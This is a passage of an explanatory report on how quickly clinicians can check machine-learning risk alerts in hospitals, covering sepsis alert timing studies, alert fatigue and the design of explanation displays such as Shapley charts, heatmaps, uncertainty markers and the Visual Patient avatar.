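More generally, if a fraction $p$ of flagged scores is correct, staff spend $t/p$ minutes checking for every true warning they find. The value of $p$ varies widely among sepsis alerts. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert, at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025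 review, gives a figure of 12% for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model.

| Share of flags that are correct | Checking time per true warning at 3 minutes each | At 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (TREWS) | 8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 16% (Zurich DCI model) | 19 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 12% (Epic Sepsis Model) | 25 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

These percentages don't rank the models fairly, because the TREWS figure measures how often clinicians agreed with an alert and the DCI figure counts hours instead of patients. But they show that a more accurate model can save as much time as a faster display. On these figures, 3-minute checks of TREWS alerts take less than twice as much time per true warning as 30-second checks of Epic alerts.

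A hospital could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more true cases. Khan and Schnipper interviewed clinicians at a Boston hospital, who rarely found that sepsis pop-ups were accurate or told them anything new. One said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." But they also thought alerts for a condition as serious as sepsis should catch nearly every case, even if that meant false alarms. If a hospital sets the threshold low enough to do that, its staff need time to check the extra alerts.

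False alarms can also make clinicians slower to look at a true warning. At the TREWS hospitals, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. So if a system sends more alerts than staff can attend to, the lead time of its correct warnings may also run out before anyone looks at them.

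### What researchers have timed

Most published times for deployed alerts are response times, which run from the alert to some recorded action. They include the time before anyone looked at the alert, so a response time of two hours could include a check that took 20 seconds.

In the TREWS study, the largest of these, the system screened 469,419 hospital visits over two years and flagged 31,591. A small icon appeared in the clinician's patient list, without interrupting other work, and the clinician could open it and record whether the patient had sepsis. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians recorded an evaluation within one hour of the alert in 53% of cases, within three hours in 73% and eventually in 89%. Some may have seen the alert and started treatment before recording anything, so they could have reacted faster than these figures suggest.

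When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it unevaluated. Answering the alert may not have caused the whole difference, because clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases first and would treat those quickly anyway. The researchers adjusted for several measures of illness but could not rule this out. Henry, Johns Hopkins and the senior researcher, Suchi Saria, were entitled to revenue from licensing the system.

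How an alert reaches staff may matter more than anything on the explanation display. In *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2017) compared sepsis alerts sent by text page with alerts shown as a yellow icon in the patient viewer of a medical intensive care unit at Mayo Clinic. The 12 participants had to acknowledge each alert by email, and the researchers measured the time until the email arrived.

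| Method | Alerts acknowledged | Median time to acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| Icon, for real patients | 5 of 148 (3%) | 274 minutes |
| Text page, simulated alert | 80 of 156 (51%) | 2 minutes |

The difference is large, but the icon's median comes from only five replies. Clinicians may have noticed other icons and treated the patients without sending an email, because the email was only for the study. Sending it didn't require a judgment about the patient, so the 2-minute figure measures how quickly a page gets a clinician's attention. A pager interrupts whatever the clinician is doing, and participants named interruption and alert fatigue as problems.

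Other studies measure the time from an alert to treatment or testing. Walter, Fullick and colleagues examined the records of 4,092 patients at an Australian hospital and found a median of 15.3 hours from the first sepsis alert to an order for a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood. Only 16.6% of patients had a culture ordered after an alert. Clinicians may have checked many of these alerts promptly and decided against a culture. Some of the 15.3-hour delay may also come from clinicians who quickly rejected an alert, observed the patient for several hours and then changed their minds.

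Computer logs can give a closer estimate of checking time. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care physicians opened. In the five minutes after opening an alert, physicians spent a median of 64 seconds on that patient, including time in the patient's record. When they did not open the record, they kept the alert on screen for a median of 15 seconds. These physicians were not treating emergencies, and most of the alerts only supplied information. The same method could still work in intensive care, where logs could record when a clinician opened a risk score, what else they viewed and when they placed an order, but not any check they made by walking to the bedside.

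### Sepsis alerts that waited for symptoms

Hospitals can also affect lead time by choosing when an alert appears. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. Following feedback from clinicians, the hospital's version alerted them only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The physicians wanted to confirm a warning by seeing the patient themselves. The researchers argue that clinicians may reject a prediction that comes too early to verify, and then trust the system less.

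Bienefeld and colleagues say that clinicians trusted the alerts only once symptoms appeared, which is a somewhat stronger claim than this evidence supports. The hospital did not compare delayed alerts with earlier ones, and Henry and colleagues say only that the delay "likely contributed to trust." The clinicians gave other reasons for trusting TREWS, such as their own experience with it and colleagues' recommendations. They also preferred it to the previous alert, which kept warning them about patients they had already assessed.

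If a hospital delays an alert by $h$ hours, the clinical limit falls by the same amount, to $L - h - d - a$. For example, if a model could warn staff 6 hours before they would otherwise recognize sepsis, waiting 4 hours for symptoms would leave 2 hours to notice the alert, check it and start treatment. The interview study does not report how much lead time the hospital actually lost.

The delay may still be worthwhile. An early alert is of little use if clinicians dismiss it, and it adds to the number they have to check. The larger TREWS study gives some support for this concern. Clinicians dismissed 712 (29%) of the 2,463 alerts that they evaluated within three hours for patients who had sepsis and received a substantial course of antibiotics. Henry and colleagues found that dismissal was more likely when key symptoms were absent, and in the evening and at night. They suspect that a heavy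 workload at those times made dismissing an alert seem quicker than completing the documentation.

When asked what would convince them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, interviewees mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis. Clinicians would gain this trust before the next alert, so building it would not take time away from checking the prediction.

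The care team cannot wait for symptoms when a sedated patient is at risk of delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI). It has to decide in advance how to respond to a high score that it cannot confirm at the bedside, for example by ordering a scan.

A model can also lose lead time without anyone choosing a delay. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 article, the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Part of its apparent success came from tests and treatments that clinicians had already started. An alert that relies on these leaves nothing useful to check, because the team is already acting. The article also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged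 only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

### Time scales for four conditions

The time available for a check depends on how quickly the condition develops and how quickly staff can confirm it.

| Condition | Time scale | What staff can check at once |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed cerebral ischemia | Usually begins 3 to 14 days after the hemorrhage; treatment is urgent once it starts | Speech and movement in an awake patient, but very little in a sedated one |
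| Sepsis | Hours | Temperature, blood pressure, breathing and recent blood tests |
| Stroke | Starts suddenly; treatment options narrow over hours | Speech, face and limb movement, followed by a brain scan |
| Impending intubation | Minutes to hours | Breathing effort, breathing rate and oxygen level |

Clinicians get the most notice of delayed cerebral ischemia, because they know from the day of the hemorrhage which patients are at risk and roughly when. They can use that time to arrange access to a scanner and agree on how to respond to a high score. But even in an awake patient, a new deficit can begin just after a routine examination and go unnoticed until the next one, so days of notice do not guarantee much time to check a particular alarm.

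Sepsis leaves less time for a check. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, note that a patient can die within a few hours of the first symptoms, while a blood culture takes at least 8 hours to give a result, so clinicians have to decide without it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports lead times for sepsis models of 4 to 12 hours before clinical recognition. With a four-hour lead time, an alert that goes unnoticed for three hours leaves one hour for both the check and the first antibiotics. The 274-minute median for the Mayo Clinic icon is longer than that entire lead time.

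Once a stroke has begun, the time available for a check depends on how much of the treatment window remains, rather than on lead time. For drugs that dissolve a clot, the window is usually 4.5 hours from the first symptoms. Some patients can have the clot removed through a catheter up to 24 hours after onset. If a patient arrives 3 hours after symptoms began and the scan and preparation take an hour, 30 minutes remain before the drug window closes. Delay within those 30 minutes still does harm, because brain tissue continues to die while the team deliberates. The most useful check is one that staff can do while the patient is on the way to the scanner.

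Intubation means placing a tube in the windpipe so that a ventilator can breathe for the patient. A patient may struggle to breathe for hours and then need the tube within minutes. A score that predicts the need for intubation gives the team time to prepare drugs and equipment and to call an experienced colleague. These steps do little harm if the warning is wrong. Staff can also check the score quickly, because failing breathing is usually visible at the bedside. They can start preparing before finishing the check, and leave the longer assessment for the decision to insert the tube.

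## What to show first, and in which chart

A clinician with 30 seconds for a risk score can read only part of a screen, so the designer has to decide what appears before anyone clicks, and in what form. This first view could include the score, the baseline risk, the recent trend, the main contributors to the score and some indication of its uncertainty. Each item takes time to read, so it is worth including only if the clinician needs it and would otherwise have to look it up or work it out.

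Researchers can measure which display clinicians prefer, how accurately they read each one, and how long they take. These measures may favor different displays, because people can like a chart that they often misread. Preference is the easiest to measure, but it is weak evidence that a display helps clinicians check a prediction quickly and correctly.

### Five designs for a pediatric intensive care unit

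Barda and colleagues proposed a framework of questions for designing an explanation display:

- **Who** will read it, and how much do they know about medicine and about models?
- **When and where** will they read it, and how much time and attention will they have?
- **Why** do they want it? They may want to verify a prediction, learn something about the patient, improve the model or show that it complies with a rule.
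- **What** should the explanation contain?
- **How** should the display present it?

Knowing the reader, the setting and the purpose narrows the choice of content and format. In this case, the readers were nurses and physicians who knew little about predictive models, worked under time pressure, and wanted to verify individual predictions and get information for a decision. The researchers concluded that the display should show which inputs had pushed a patient's score up or down. Previous research gave little guidance on how to present this, so they built five prototypes.

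The underlying model used 146 inputs to predict death in hospital 24 hours ahead, with an AUC of 0.94. All five prototypes explained its scores with Shapley values.

| Prototype | Contributors | Arrangement | Risk format | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual inputs | None | Odds | Tornado plot |
| 2 | Grouped by measurement | Raising or lowering risk | Probability | Tornado plot |
| 3 | Grouped by measurement | Raising or lowering risk | Probability | Force plot |
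| 4 | Individual inputs | Raising or lowering risk | Probability | Tornado plot |
| 5 | Grouped by measurement | Raising or lowering risk, and type of assessment | Probability | Tornado plot |

The 21 clinicians attended one of three focus groups, each about 90 minutes long. They discussed the model, criticized the prototypes and filled in a questionnaire about which design options they preferred. The researchers did not time the participants or test whether they read the charts correctly.

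Some preferences are also hard to interpret because the prototypes differed in several ways at once. The only prototype that showed odds was also the only one that did not arrange its contributors, and the only one with a force plot was also the only one without interactive options. A participant who disliked the force plot may partly have disliked the lack of interaction. Participants' spoken comments help to separate these reasons, but they come from one hospital, and some sessions included only one profession.

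### A percentage beside its baseline

Barda and colleagues found that clinicians in all roles preferred a percentage to odds, which are the probability $p$ that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Showing risk as a percentage saves the reader from having to convert odds. A risk of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.67, which a hurried reader could mistake for a risk of 67%. Odds also make each input's contribution harder to interpret. An input that doubles the odds raises a risk of 2% to about 4%, but a risk of 40% to 57%.

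A colored band such as "low" or "high" is even quicker to read, but it can hide a large risk. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an early-warning prototype for heart failure that treats any predicted risk from 0 to 33% as low. A patient with a 30% risk of serious deterioration would fall into that band, even if the average patient's risk were only 2%. With a band, clinicians don't have to judge the number themselves, but they depend on the designer's judgment of what counts as low.

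The pediatric prototypes already displayed the baseline risk, but participants asked for it to be more prominent. They worried more about a 40% risk if the baseline was 2%. Barda and colleagues therefore put the predicted risk and the baseline together at the top of their final design, both as percentages. Clinicians have one more number to read, but they don't have to remember how common the event is.

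The choice of baseline matters because a Shapley chart usually starts from the model's average score in its developers' data, which may contain a far higher share of cases than a real unit does. In the data behind one intubation model, for example, the developers included one intubated patient for every two others. The Zurich model for delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) has a similar gap, between 41% of patients in its data and about 13% of hours in one part of the stay.

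A score of 50% looks unremarkable beside a baseline of 41% but alarming beside one of 13%. Before comparing scores with the ward's own average, developers need to adjust them so that, for example, about 20% of patients who score 20% go on to have the event. Without this adjustment, the comparison would be unfair because the scores would still be too high for the ward, as the Zurich scores probably are.

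### Whether the risk is rising

*DeltaSHAP* (2025), a paper on explaining changes in a patient's risk, gives the example of a 40% risk of sepsis. A patient whose risk was 70% earlier is improving, while one whose risk was 10% is getting much worse, so the appropriate response may be very different even though the score is the same.

Participants in Barda and colleagues' study similarly said that a patient whose predicted risk has been high for several days may concern them less than one whose risk is lower but has just gone up. Several nurses said trends and baselines were important for judging whether a prediction mattered clinically. The final display did not show trends, however, because the researchers had set out to explain single predictions.

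A small line chart of recent scores beside the current one saves the clinician from looking up earlier scores or trying to remember them. The chart is easy to read if its vertical scale stays fixed. If the scale adjusts to the data, a rise from 10% to 13% can look as steep as a rise from 10% to 70%. The designer also has to choose how much history to show. Intensive care staff may want up to three days, while emergency staff usually need less. A flat line can be misleading, since it may mean that the patient is stable or only that no new test results have arrived.

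The trend shows that the score changed but not why. *Interpretable recurrent neural network models for dynamic prediction* includes a chart meant to show both. It plots the predicted risk that a patient will not manage without a breathing tube after its removal. At each time point, red bars above the line mark the three inputs that raised the risk most, and blue bars below it mark those that lowered it. But the bars are labeled with identification numbers, so the reader has to look up the input names in a separate table. For a quick check, the names should be on the chart.

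### How many contributors, and in what groups

The contributors show the clinician what drove the score. Many of the pediatric model's 146 inputs described the same measurement in different ways, such as the latest creatinine value and its rise since the lowest value. Clinicians preferred one bar for each measurement to a separate bar for each input. Grouping inputs this way shortens the chart and matches how clinicians think about a patient.

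Nurses tended to prefer a simple, fixed display that grouped the factors contributing to the score by type of assessment, such as laboratory tests or vital signs. They wanted information they could act on or use to justify calling a physician. Physicians preferred a display they could explore. A shared first view could follow the nurses' preference, since physicians can open more detail when they have time.

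Grouping can also hide large effects that offset each other, because the bar for a group shows the sum of its features' Shapley values. Suppose a patient's low blood pressure adds 10 percentage points to the score, while its recent improvement subtracts 9. The combined bar shows +1, and the clinician may conclude that blood pressure hardly mattered. To prevent this, the display could mark any group that contains large opposing effects.

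It is less clear how many bars to show, because the focus groups did not test how many contributors clinicians could read in a given time. If a display shows only the largest few, it should add a bar for all the others combined. Otherwise the visible bars won't account for the whole score, and the clinician can't tell how much is missing.

### What to say about uncertainty

Knowing how uncertain a score is helps a clinician decide how much weight to give it. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, asked five clinicians at a pediatric hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest in the next 10 minutes. The clinicians looked at three hand-drawn sketches of the model's score over time.

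All five clinicians at first preferred a sketch called errorCloud because it showed both the value and its error. But when they discussed what they would do for the patient, it mainly prompted them to talk about the score. The errorBlob sketch, which used space to emphasize periods of low uncertainty, led all five to discuss how the score and its uncertainty were related, though two found it unintuitive. All five distrusted the predictions in errorFade, which used color to emphasize periods of high uncertainty, because the changing color reminded them of a faulty monitor.

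The sketch they liked best was therefore different from the one that made them think most about uncertainty. All five also said they would reassess a patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the score was. They said this when interviewed, and clinicians with many alerts to answer might behave differently. But reassessing the patient is sensible when the model gives 10 minutes' warning, which leaves little time for anything else.

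The clinicians cared more about where the uncertainty came from. Four of the five said they gave less weight to a model when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off. Harrigan and colleagues recommend making the sources of uncertainty easy to see. The message "Heart sensor disconnected" takes about as long to read as "±15 points", and staff can see from it what to fix.

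A numerical range still helps when it could change the decision. For example, a hypothetical unit orders a scan if the risk is above 15%. If a patient's score is 40%, with a range of 25 to 55%, the team would order the scan anyway, so the range only gives them more to read. The team has good reason to look further when the score is 20% and the range is 5 to 35%, because the range includes 15%. A display could show the range only when it includes the threshold.

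### One patient in three charts

In this invented example, a patient with pneumonia may soon need intubation. The average risk in the comparison group is 10%, and the model gives this patient a risk of 40%. Six contributors account for the 30-percentage-point difference: breathing rate (+14), supplied oxygen (+12), heart rate (+8), alertness (−5), blood pressure (+3) and age (−2).

A **tornado plot** gives each contributor a horizontal bar that starts from a central line. Bars point right for contributors that raise the risk and left for those that lower it. The longest is at the top, so the chart narrows downward like a tornado. The clinician can read "breathing rate, +14" and "supplied oxygen, +12" and stop there. Contributors are easy to compare because all the bars start from the same line. The chart shows less clearly how they add up to 40%, so the score and the baseline need to appear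 separately.

A **force plot** joins all the contributors end to end in one strip along a risk scale. The segments that raise the risk total 37 points and run from 3% to 40%, the patient's score. The segments that lower it total 7 points and run from 40% to 47%. The baseline of 10% falls within the raising segments.

The force plot shows the opposing contributions and the final score in one line, but its ends are confusing because neither is a predicted risk. For this patient, the left end (3%) is the baseline minus all the lowering contributions, and the right end (47%) is the baseline plus all the raising ones. This layout may be one reason some of Barda and colleagues' participants found the force plot confusing. Preferences between the two charts were mixed, but the researchers chose the tornado plot because of that confusion.

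A **heatmap over time** has a row for each contributor and a column for each time. Each cell's color shows how much that contributor raised or lowered the score at that time. Some heatmaps also print the patient's measurement in the cell. In the following table, the number in parentheses stands for the color.

| | 5 hours ago | 3 hours ago | 1 hour ago | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 (+1) | 24 (+4) | 29 (+10) | 32 (+14) |
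| Supplied oxygen | 30% (+1) | 40% (+5) | 50% (+9) | 60% (+12) |
| Heartbeats per minute | 92 (+2) | 98 (+3) | 108 (+6) | 115 (+8) |
| Other contributors combined | (−4) | (−4) | (−4) | (−4) |
| **Predicted risk** | **10%** | **18%** | **31%** | **40%** |

To read the heatmap, the clinician starts with the darkest cells in the last column and follows those rows back to the left. Here the breathing rate has worsened steadily, which a tornado plot of the current score would not show. The heatmap also shows that the risk rose by 9 points in the past hour, with 4 points from breathing rate, 3 from oxygen and 2 from heart rate.

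Clinicians can't add up shades of color by eye, so a heatmap needs the predicted risk beside it. They also have to remember that a cell's color shows the effect on the score and the printed number shows the measurement, so a dark cell may contain a normal value.

### The chart clinicians preferred and the charts they understood

A survey published in January 2026 compared time-aware versions of these charts, used to explain a model's predictions of intubation within the next hour. The model used six hours of data on ten measurements, such as heart rate and supplied oxygen. The researchers recruited clinicians online and kept 206 responses after quality checks. Participants answered seven multiple-choice questions about what the charts showed, then rated how useful and easy to use the charts were.

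| Chart | Share of clinicians who preferred it | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap with measurements and contributions | About 55% | 76% |
| Force plot over time | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart over time | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians also rated the heatmap highest for usefulness and ease of use, and were most willing to use it. But they got 24% of the questions about it wrong, three times the error rate for the force plot. The researchers think the heatmap was popular because it shows measurements and contributions in one view, so clinicians don't have to connect separate charts in their heads. They argue that this suits intensive care, where time is short. But the survey didn't measure speed, so it can't show that the heatmap makes checking a prediction faster.

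The comprehension scores may not compare the charts completely fairly. The overall average was 78%, but the simple average of the three scores is 86%, so the charts probably had different numbers of questions. The heatmap questions may also have been harder because the heatmap contains more information. Practice might close much of the gap, but until someone tests that, a unit that chooses the heatmap should train its staff and check that they read it correctly.

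These clinicians were more positive about a heatmap than the Zurich attending physician who called one unnecessary, perhaps because the Zurich heatmap did not include the measurements themselves, or because the blood tests it covered were less familiar as warning signs. Any intensive care clinician knows why a rising breathing rate matters before intubation.

The strongest contributor in the intubation model was the current amount of supplied oxygen. Staff set this themselves, usually because they have already noticed that the patient is struggling. A chart with this contributor at the top is easy to believe, but the team may learn little from it.

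### How contributor charts compare with other explanations

Contributor charts did well in a study at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to review predictions about whether emergency patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. The clinicians saw each prediction explained with a Shapley chart, a decision tree with if-then rules and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the inputs depend on one another).

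Infectious disease specialists preferred the Shapley chart in 72% of their reviews. Emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. The clinicians also rated how understandable each explanation was, but the questionnaire did not test whether they had understood it.

The study is unusual because it also measured reading time, for two clinicians who said their thoughts aloud as they worked.

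| Explanation | Average reading time |
|---|---|
| Shapley chart | 17 seconds |
| Bayesian network | 20 to 30 seconds |
| Decision tree | More than 30 seconds |

Of the two clinicians, the emergency physician particularly liked the decision tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts emergency physicians use. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that this resemblance supports rapid decisions, but both clinicians spent the most time on the tree. A familiar format may therefore seem quick to read even when it isn't. The times are only a rough guide, since talking slows people down and the boundaries between explanations were sometimes unclear.

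If each Shapley chart takes 17 seconds to read, a unit with 24 scores a day would spend about 7 minutes a day on them. That is manageable, but it doesn't include the time spent looking at the patient's data. Clinicians can also read a chart quickly and still miss a wrong prediction. The ten clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, even though half were wrong.

University of Bristol researchers plan to measure how quickly and accurately clinicians interpret different explanations, according to the Elizabeth Blackwell Institute's *Evaluating Explainable AI for healthcare*.

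Haas and colleagues also found a preference for contributor charts when they interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany. Each participant saw three explanations of the same heart failure prediction, which used seven clinical measurements. Most preferred the Shapley chart because its graphics gave a quick overview, although some found the axis labels unclear at first. Participants also asked for normal ranges and trends. They found short if-then rules called Anchors too superficial, but valued counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to differ for the prediction to change, because these seemed to suggest possible actions. The study examined preference and perceived understanding but did not measure speed.

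A Shapley chart did much worse when clinicians had no introduction to it. *Towards Trustful Machine Learning for Antimicrobial Therapy* (2025) evaluated a dashboard that predicts the concentration of piperacillin, a common antibiotic, in a patient's blood. Seven clinicians in Ghent, Belgium, used it for five patient cases without guidance. They rated how much each part of the dashboard helped explain the prediction and described in their own words what they thought it meant.

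The three highest ratings went to the predicted concentration, the last dose and the range between too little and too much of the drug. None of these explains the model. All three were visible from the start, whereas users had to open the explanations to see them. Several of the seven participants could not fully understand the Shapley chart, but all seven correctly interpreted curves showing how the prediction would change if one input changed.

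The study measured perceived helpfulness and, informally, comprehension. With seven participants, it can't show which chart is best, but it supports showing a prediction beside something familiar before any Shapley values. For a drug level, the familiar reference is the therapeutic range, and for a risk score the closest equivalent is the baseline, possibly with the threshold at which the unit usually acts.

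The dashboard's Shapley chart used green for inputs that raised the predicted concentration and red for those that lowered it. The breathing-tube chart used red for inputs that raised the risk, and the Zurich prototype used pink. Staff who use several tools could easily misread whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, so a hospital should choose one color scheme for all of them and add a plus or minus sign to each input.

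### Vital signs as an animated patient

Visual Patient, an animated figure for patient monitoring, is one of several displays designed to be read at a glance. It shows measurements through its appearance. For example, its skin turns purple when oxygen is low, and its body pulses faster when the heart rate is high. *Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients’ Perception* dates the first version to 2018, and Philips has offered a commercial version in Europe since 2023. The group at University Hospital Zurich that invented the avatar has also done much of the research on it.

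Designing for short glances makes sense because intensive care staff look at the patient monitor for an estimated 3% of their working time, or just under 15 minutes in an eight-hour shift (estimate cited in Viautour, Naegeli and colleagues, 2023, *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information*).

Studies of the avatar often test comprehension by giving participants a limited time to look and then asking them what they saw. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* reviews the developers' early experiments, and *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction* tested 42 anesthesia providers after a half-hour class.

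| Source | Viewing time | Avatar compared with a conventional monitor |
|---|---|---|
| *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* | 3 seconds | More than twice as many vital signs perceived |
| *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction* | 3 seconds | Significantly more vital signs perceived |
| *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction* | 10 seconds | No significant difference |
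| Viautour and colleagues | 15 seconds | 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer |

The review also reports an advantage at 10 seconds, but a smaller one than at 3 seconds, so the avatar seems to help most when people have very little time. *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring*, an eye-tracking study, offers one explanation. Anesthesiologists looked directly at 9 of 11 vital signs more often with the avatar than with a conventional monitor. The avatar places many signs close together in a single figure, while a conventional monitor spreads numbers and curves across the screen.

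The 15-second result came from 25 nurses and 25 physicians, who also had to remember where the patient had catheters and tubes. The avatar showed these in position on the body. For the comparison, the researchers added a written list to the conventional monitor, and participants looked at it longer than at anything else, for a median of 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. Real monitors don't usually have such a list, so part of the avatar's advantage may come from the design of the comparison. More than half of the eye-tracking data were missing, mainly because of participants' glasses and technical problems.

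*Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* found that clinicians also felt more confident in their readings and perceived a lower workload with the intensive care version of the avatar. Confidence is useful only when the reading is right, so it should not replace a comprehension score.

These experiments involved current vital signs. *Using Visual Patient to Show Vital Sign Predictions* (Malorgio, Henckert and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that shows predictions as a white dashed outline over the avatar. The outline represents one of 22 predicted conditions, such as low blood pressure, and how it appears indicates how soon to expect the change. An urgent prediction flashes for 3.5 seconds in every 7. An intermediate one appears for 3.5 seconds in every 14, and a non-urgent one appears, partly transparent, for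 3.5 seconds in every 28.

Seventy physicians watched 33 short videos each. They identified the condition correctly in an estimated 93.8% of cases, but both the condition and the urgency in only 77.9%. In a later survey, about two-thirds of respondents said urgency was difficult to identify. The physicians improved as they went along, so training would probably raise their accuracy.

Participants could watch each video for up to a minute, far longer than a glance. A clinician who looks at the avatar for 3 seconds at a random moment has about a 93% chance (6.5 ÷ 7) of seeing any part of an urgent prediction, 46% for an intermediate one and 23% for a non-urgent one. Low-urgency warnings are therefore easy to miss, although they leave the most time to act. A steady symbol with a printed time, such as "20 min", would avoid this, though clinicians would have a few more characters to read.

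The avatar also does not show what drove the prediction. That may be acceptable for blood pressure, because staff can immediately look at the monitor and examine the patient. The avatar would work less well for DCI in a sedated patient, where the clinician has little to check except the data behind the score.

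## Raw values, treatments and missing data behind a score

After reading the score and its main contributors, the clinician compares them with what the team knows about the patient. The model may have used a wrong or outdated value, or it may have used a correct value without the fact that explains it. A contributor chart can't reveal either problem by itself, because it shows only how the model used the values it had.

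### A low coma score in a sedated child

The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3, for no response, to 15, for a fully alert patient. A child given a sedative and a muscle-relaxing drug can't open their eyes, speak or move, so they score 3 whatever the state of their brain.

In an invented version of the case that Barda and colleagues' focus groups discussed, a child with pneumonia scores 14 at 09:00. At 13:30 the team gives both drugs to place a breathing tube, and at 14:00 a nurse records a score of 3. The predicted risk of death reaches 40%, against a baseline of 2%.

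| Contributor | Value | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 3 | +26 points |
| Mechanical ventilation | Yes | +7 points |
| Creatinine | Rising | +5 points |

The drug entry from 13:30 overturns this score, even though most of the usual checks support it. The coma reading is accurate, recent and far below normal, and it has fallen by 11 points in five hours, so a trend line would make the child look even worse. Barda and colleagues' model had data on mechanical ventilation, but participants had to suggest adding medications.

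The clinician can't correct the score by subtracting the 26 points. In the earlier two-input example, A's Shapley value was 0.30. Subtracting it from the final output of 0.60 leaves 0.30, but the model's output with only B known was 0.20. It is safer to treat this score as weak evidence about the child while the drugs are working. The child may still be in danger, since the pneumonia was severe enough to require a breathing tube. The team has to judge the risk from other evidence, such as the coma score before sedation, oxygen levels and blood results.

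The nurse at the bedside already knows about the drugs, so the display is more likely to mislead a physician who is responsible for several patients and opens the score in another room. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol. One doctor said colleagues sometimes point out a drug or an abnormal blood test after the doctor thinks a decision has been made.

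Barda and colleagues left treatments out of their final display because they expected it to sit inside an electronic health record, where staff could easily find that information. But a clinician who doesn't suspect sedation has no reason to open the drug chart. The first view should show "sedated and paralyzed since 13:30" beside the coma score, which takes only a second or two to read.

Developers can also deal with sedation before the model calculates a score. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* describes an algorithm that treats coma readings taken under sedation as not assessable and uses the last one from before mechanical ventilation. For the child above, it would use 14. This prevents the false alarm, but the reading becomes less reliable as it ages.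 If the child had a brain hemorrhage on the second day of sedation, the algorithm would still use 14, so the display should show when that reading was taken.

The display could also add a measure that suits these patients better. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* describes the FOUR scale, which assesses brainstem reflexes and breathing instead of speech, and the RASS, which grades consciousness and sedation. A RASS reading would remind the clinician that sedation may be involved, but it can't show how much of the unresponsiveness comes from the drugs rather than the illness.

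### The errors that each kind of information can expose

| Information beside the score | Error it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current value and normal range | The model treats a value as abnormal when it is normal for this patient | Low oxygen saturation in someone with chronic lung disease |
| Direction of change | The score reflects a problem that is already improving | High creatinine that has fallen for two days |
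| Time of measurement | The score relies on an outdated result | A blood count from before a transfusion |
| Outlying reading | A measurement error drives the score | One very high breathing rate |
| Missing input | The software has filled a gap with a normal value | A coma score of 15 for a patient nobody assessed |
| Recent treatments | The model mistakes a drug's effect for illness, or treatment hides the illness | A low coma score under sedation |
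| Examination findings | The patient has a problem that the model has no input for | New arm weakness |

### Raw values and single odd readings

The pediatric model sorted numerical values into ranges, so a contributor could appear on the chart as "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 since its lowest value. Rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 2.0 to 2.4 would both fit that label, although the first more than doubles the level and the second adds a fifth. Barda and colleagues' participants wanted to see the size of the rise, the current value and the minimum. A table of raw values can show all three. They also asked for plainer wording, such as "Cr has increased since minimum value".

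Participants often used the time-series plots of laboratory tests and vital signs to investigate suspicious values and to learn what was normal for the patient. They asked to see several plots at once, with the readings behind the model's inputs highlighted. The final display does this, and loads the plot for a contributor when the user selects it. Highlighting should save time when a plot contains dozens of readings, because the clinician can see immediately whether the model relied on a single spike.

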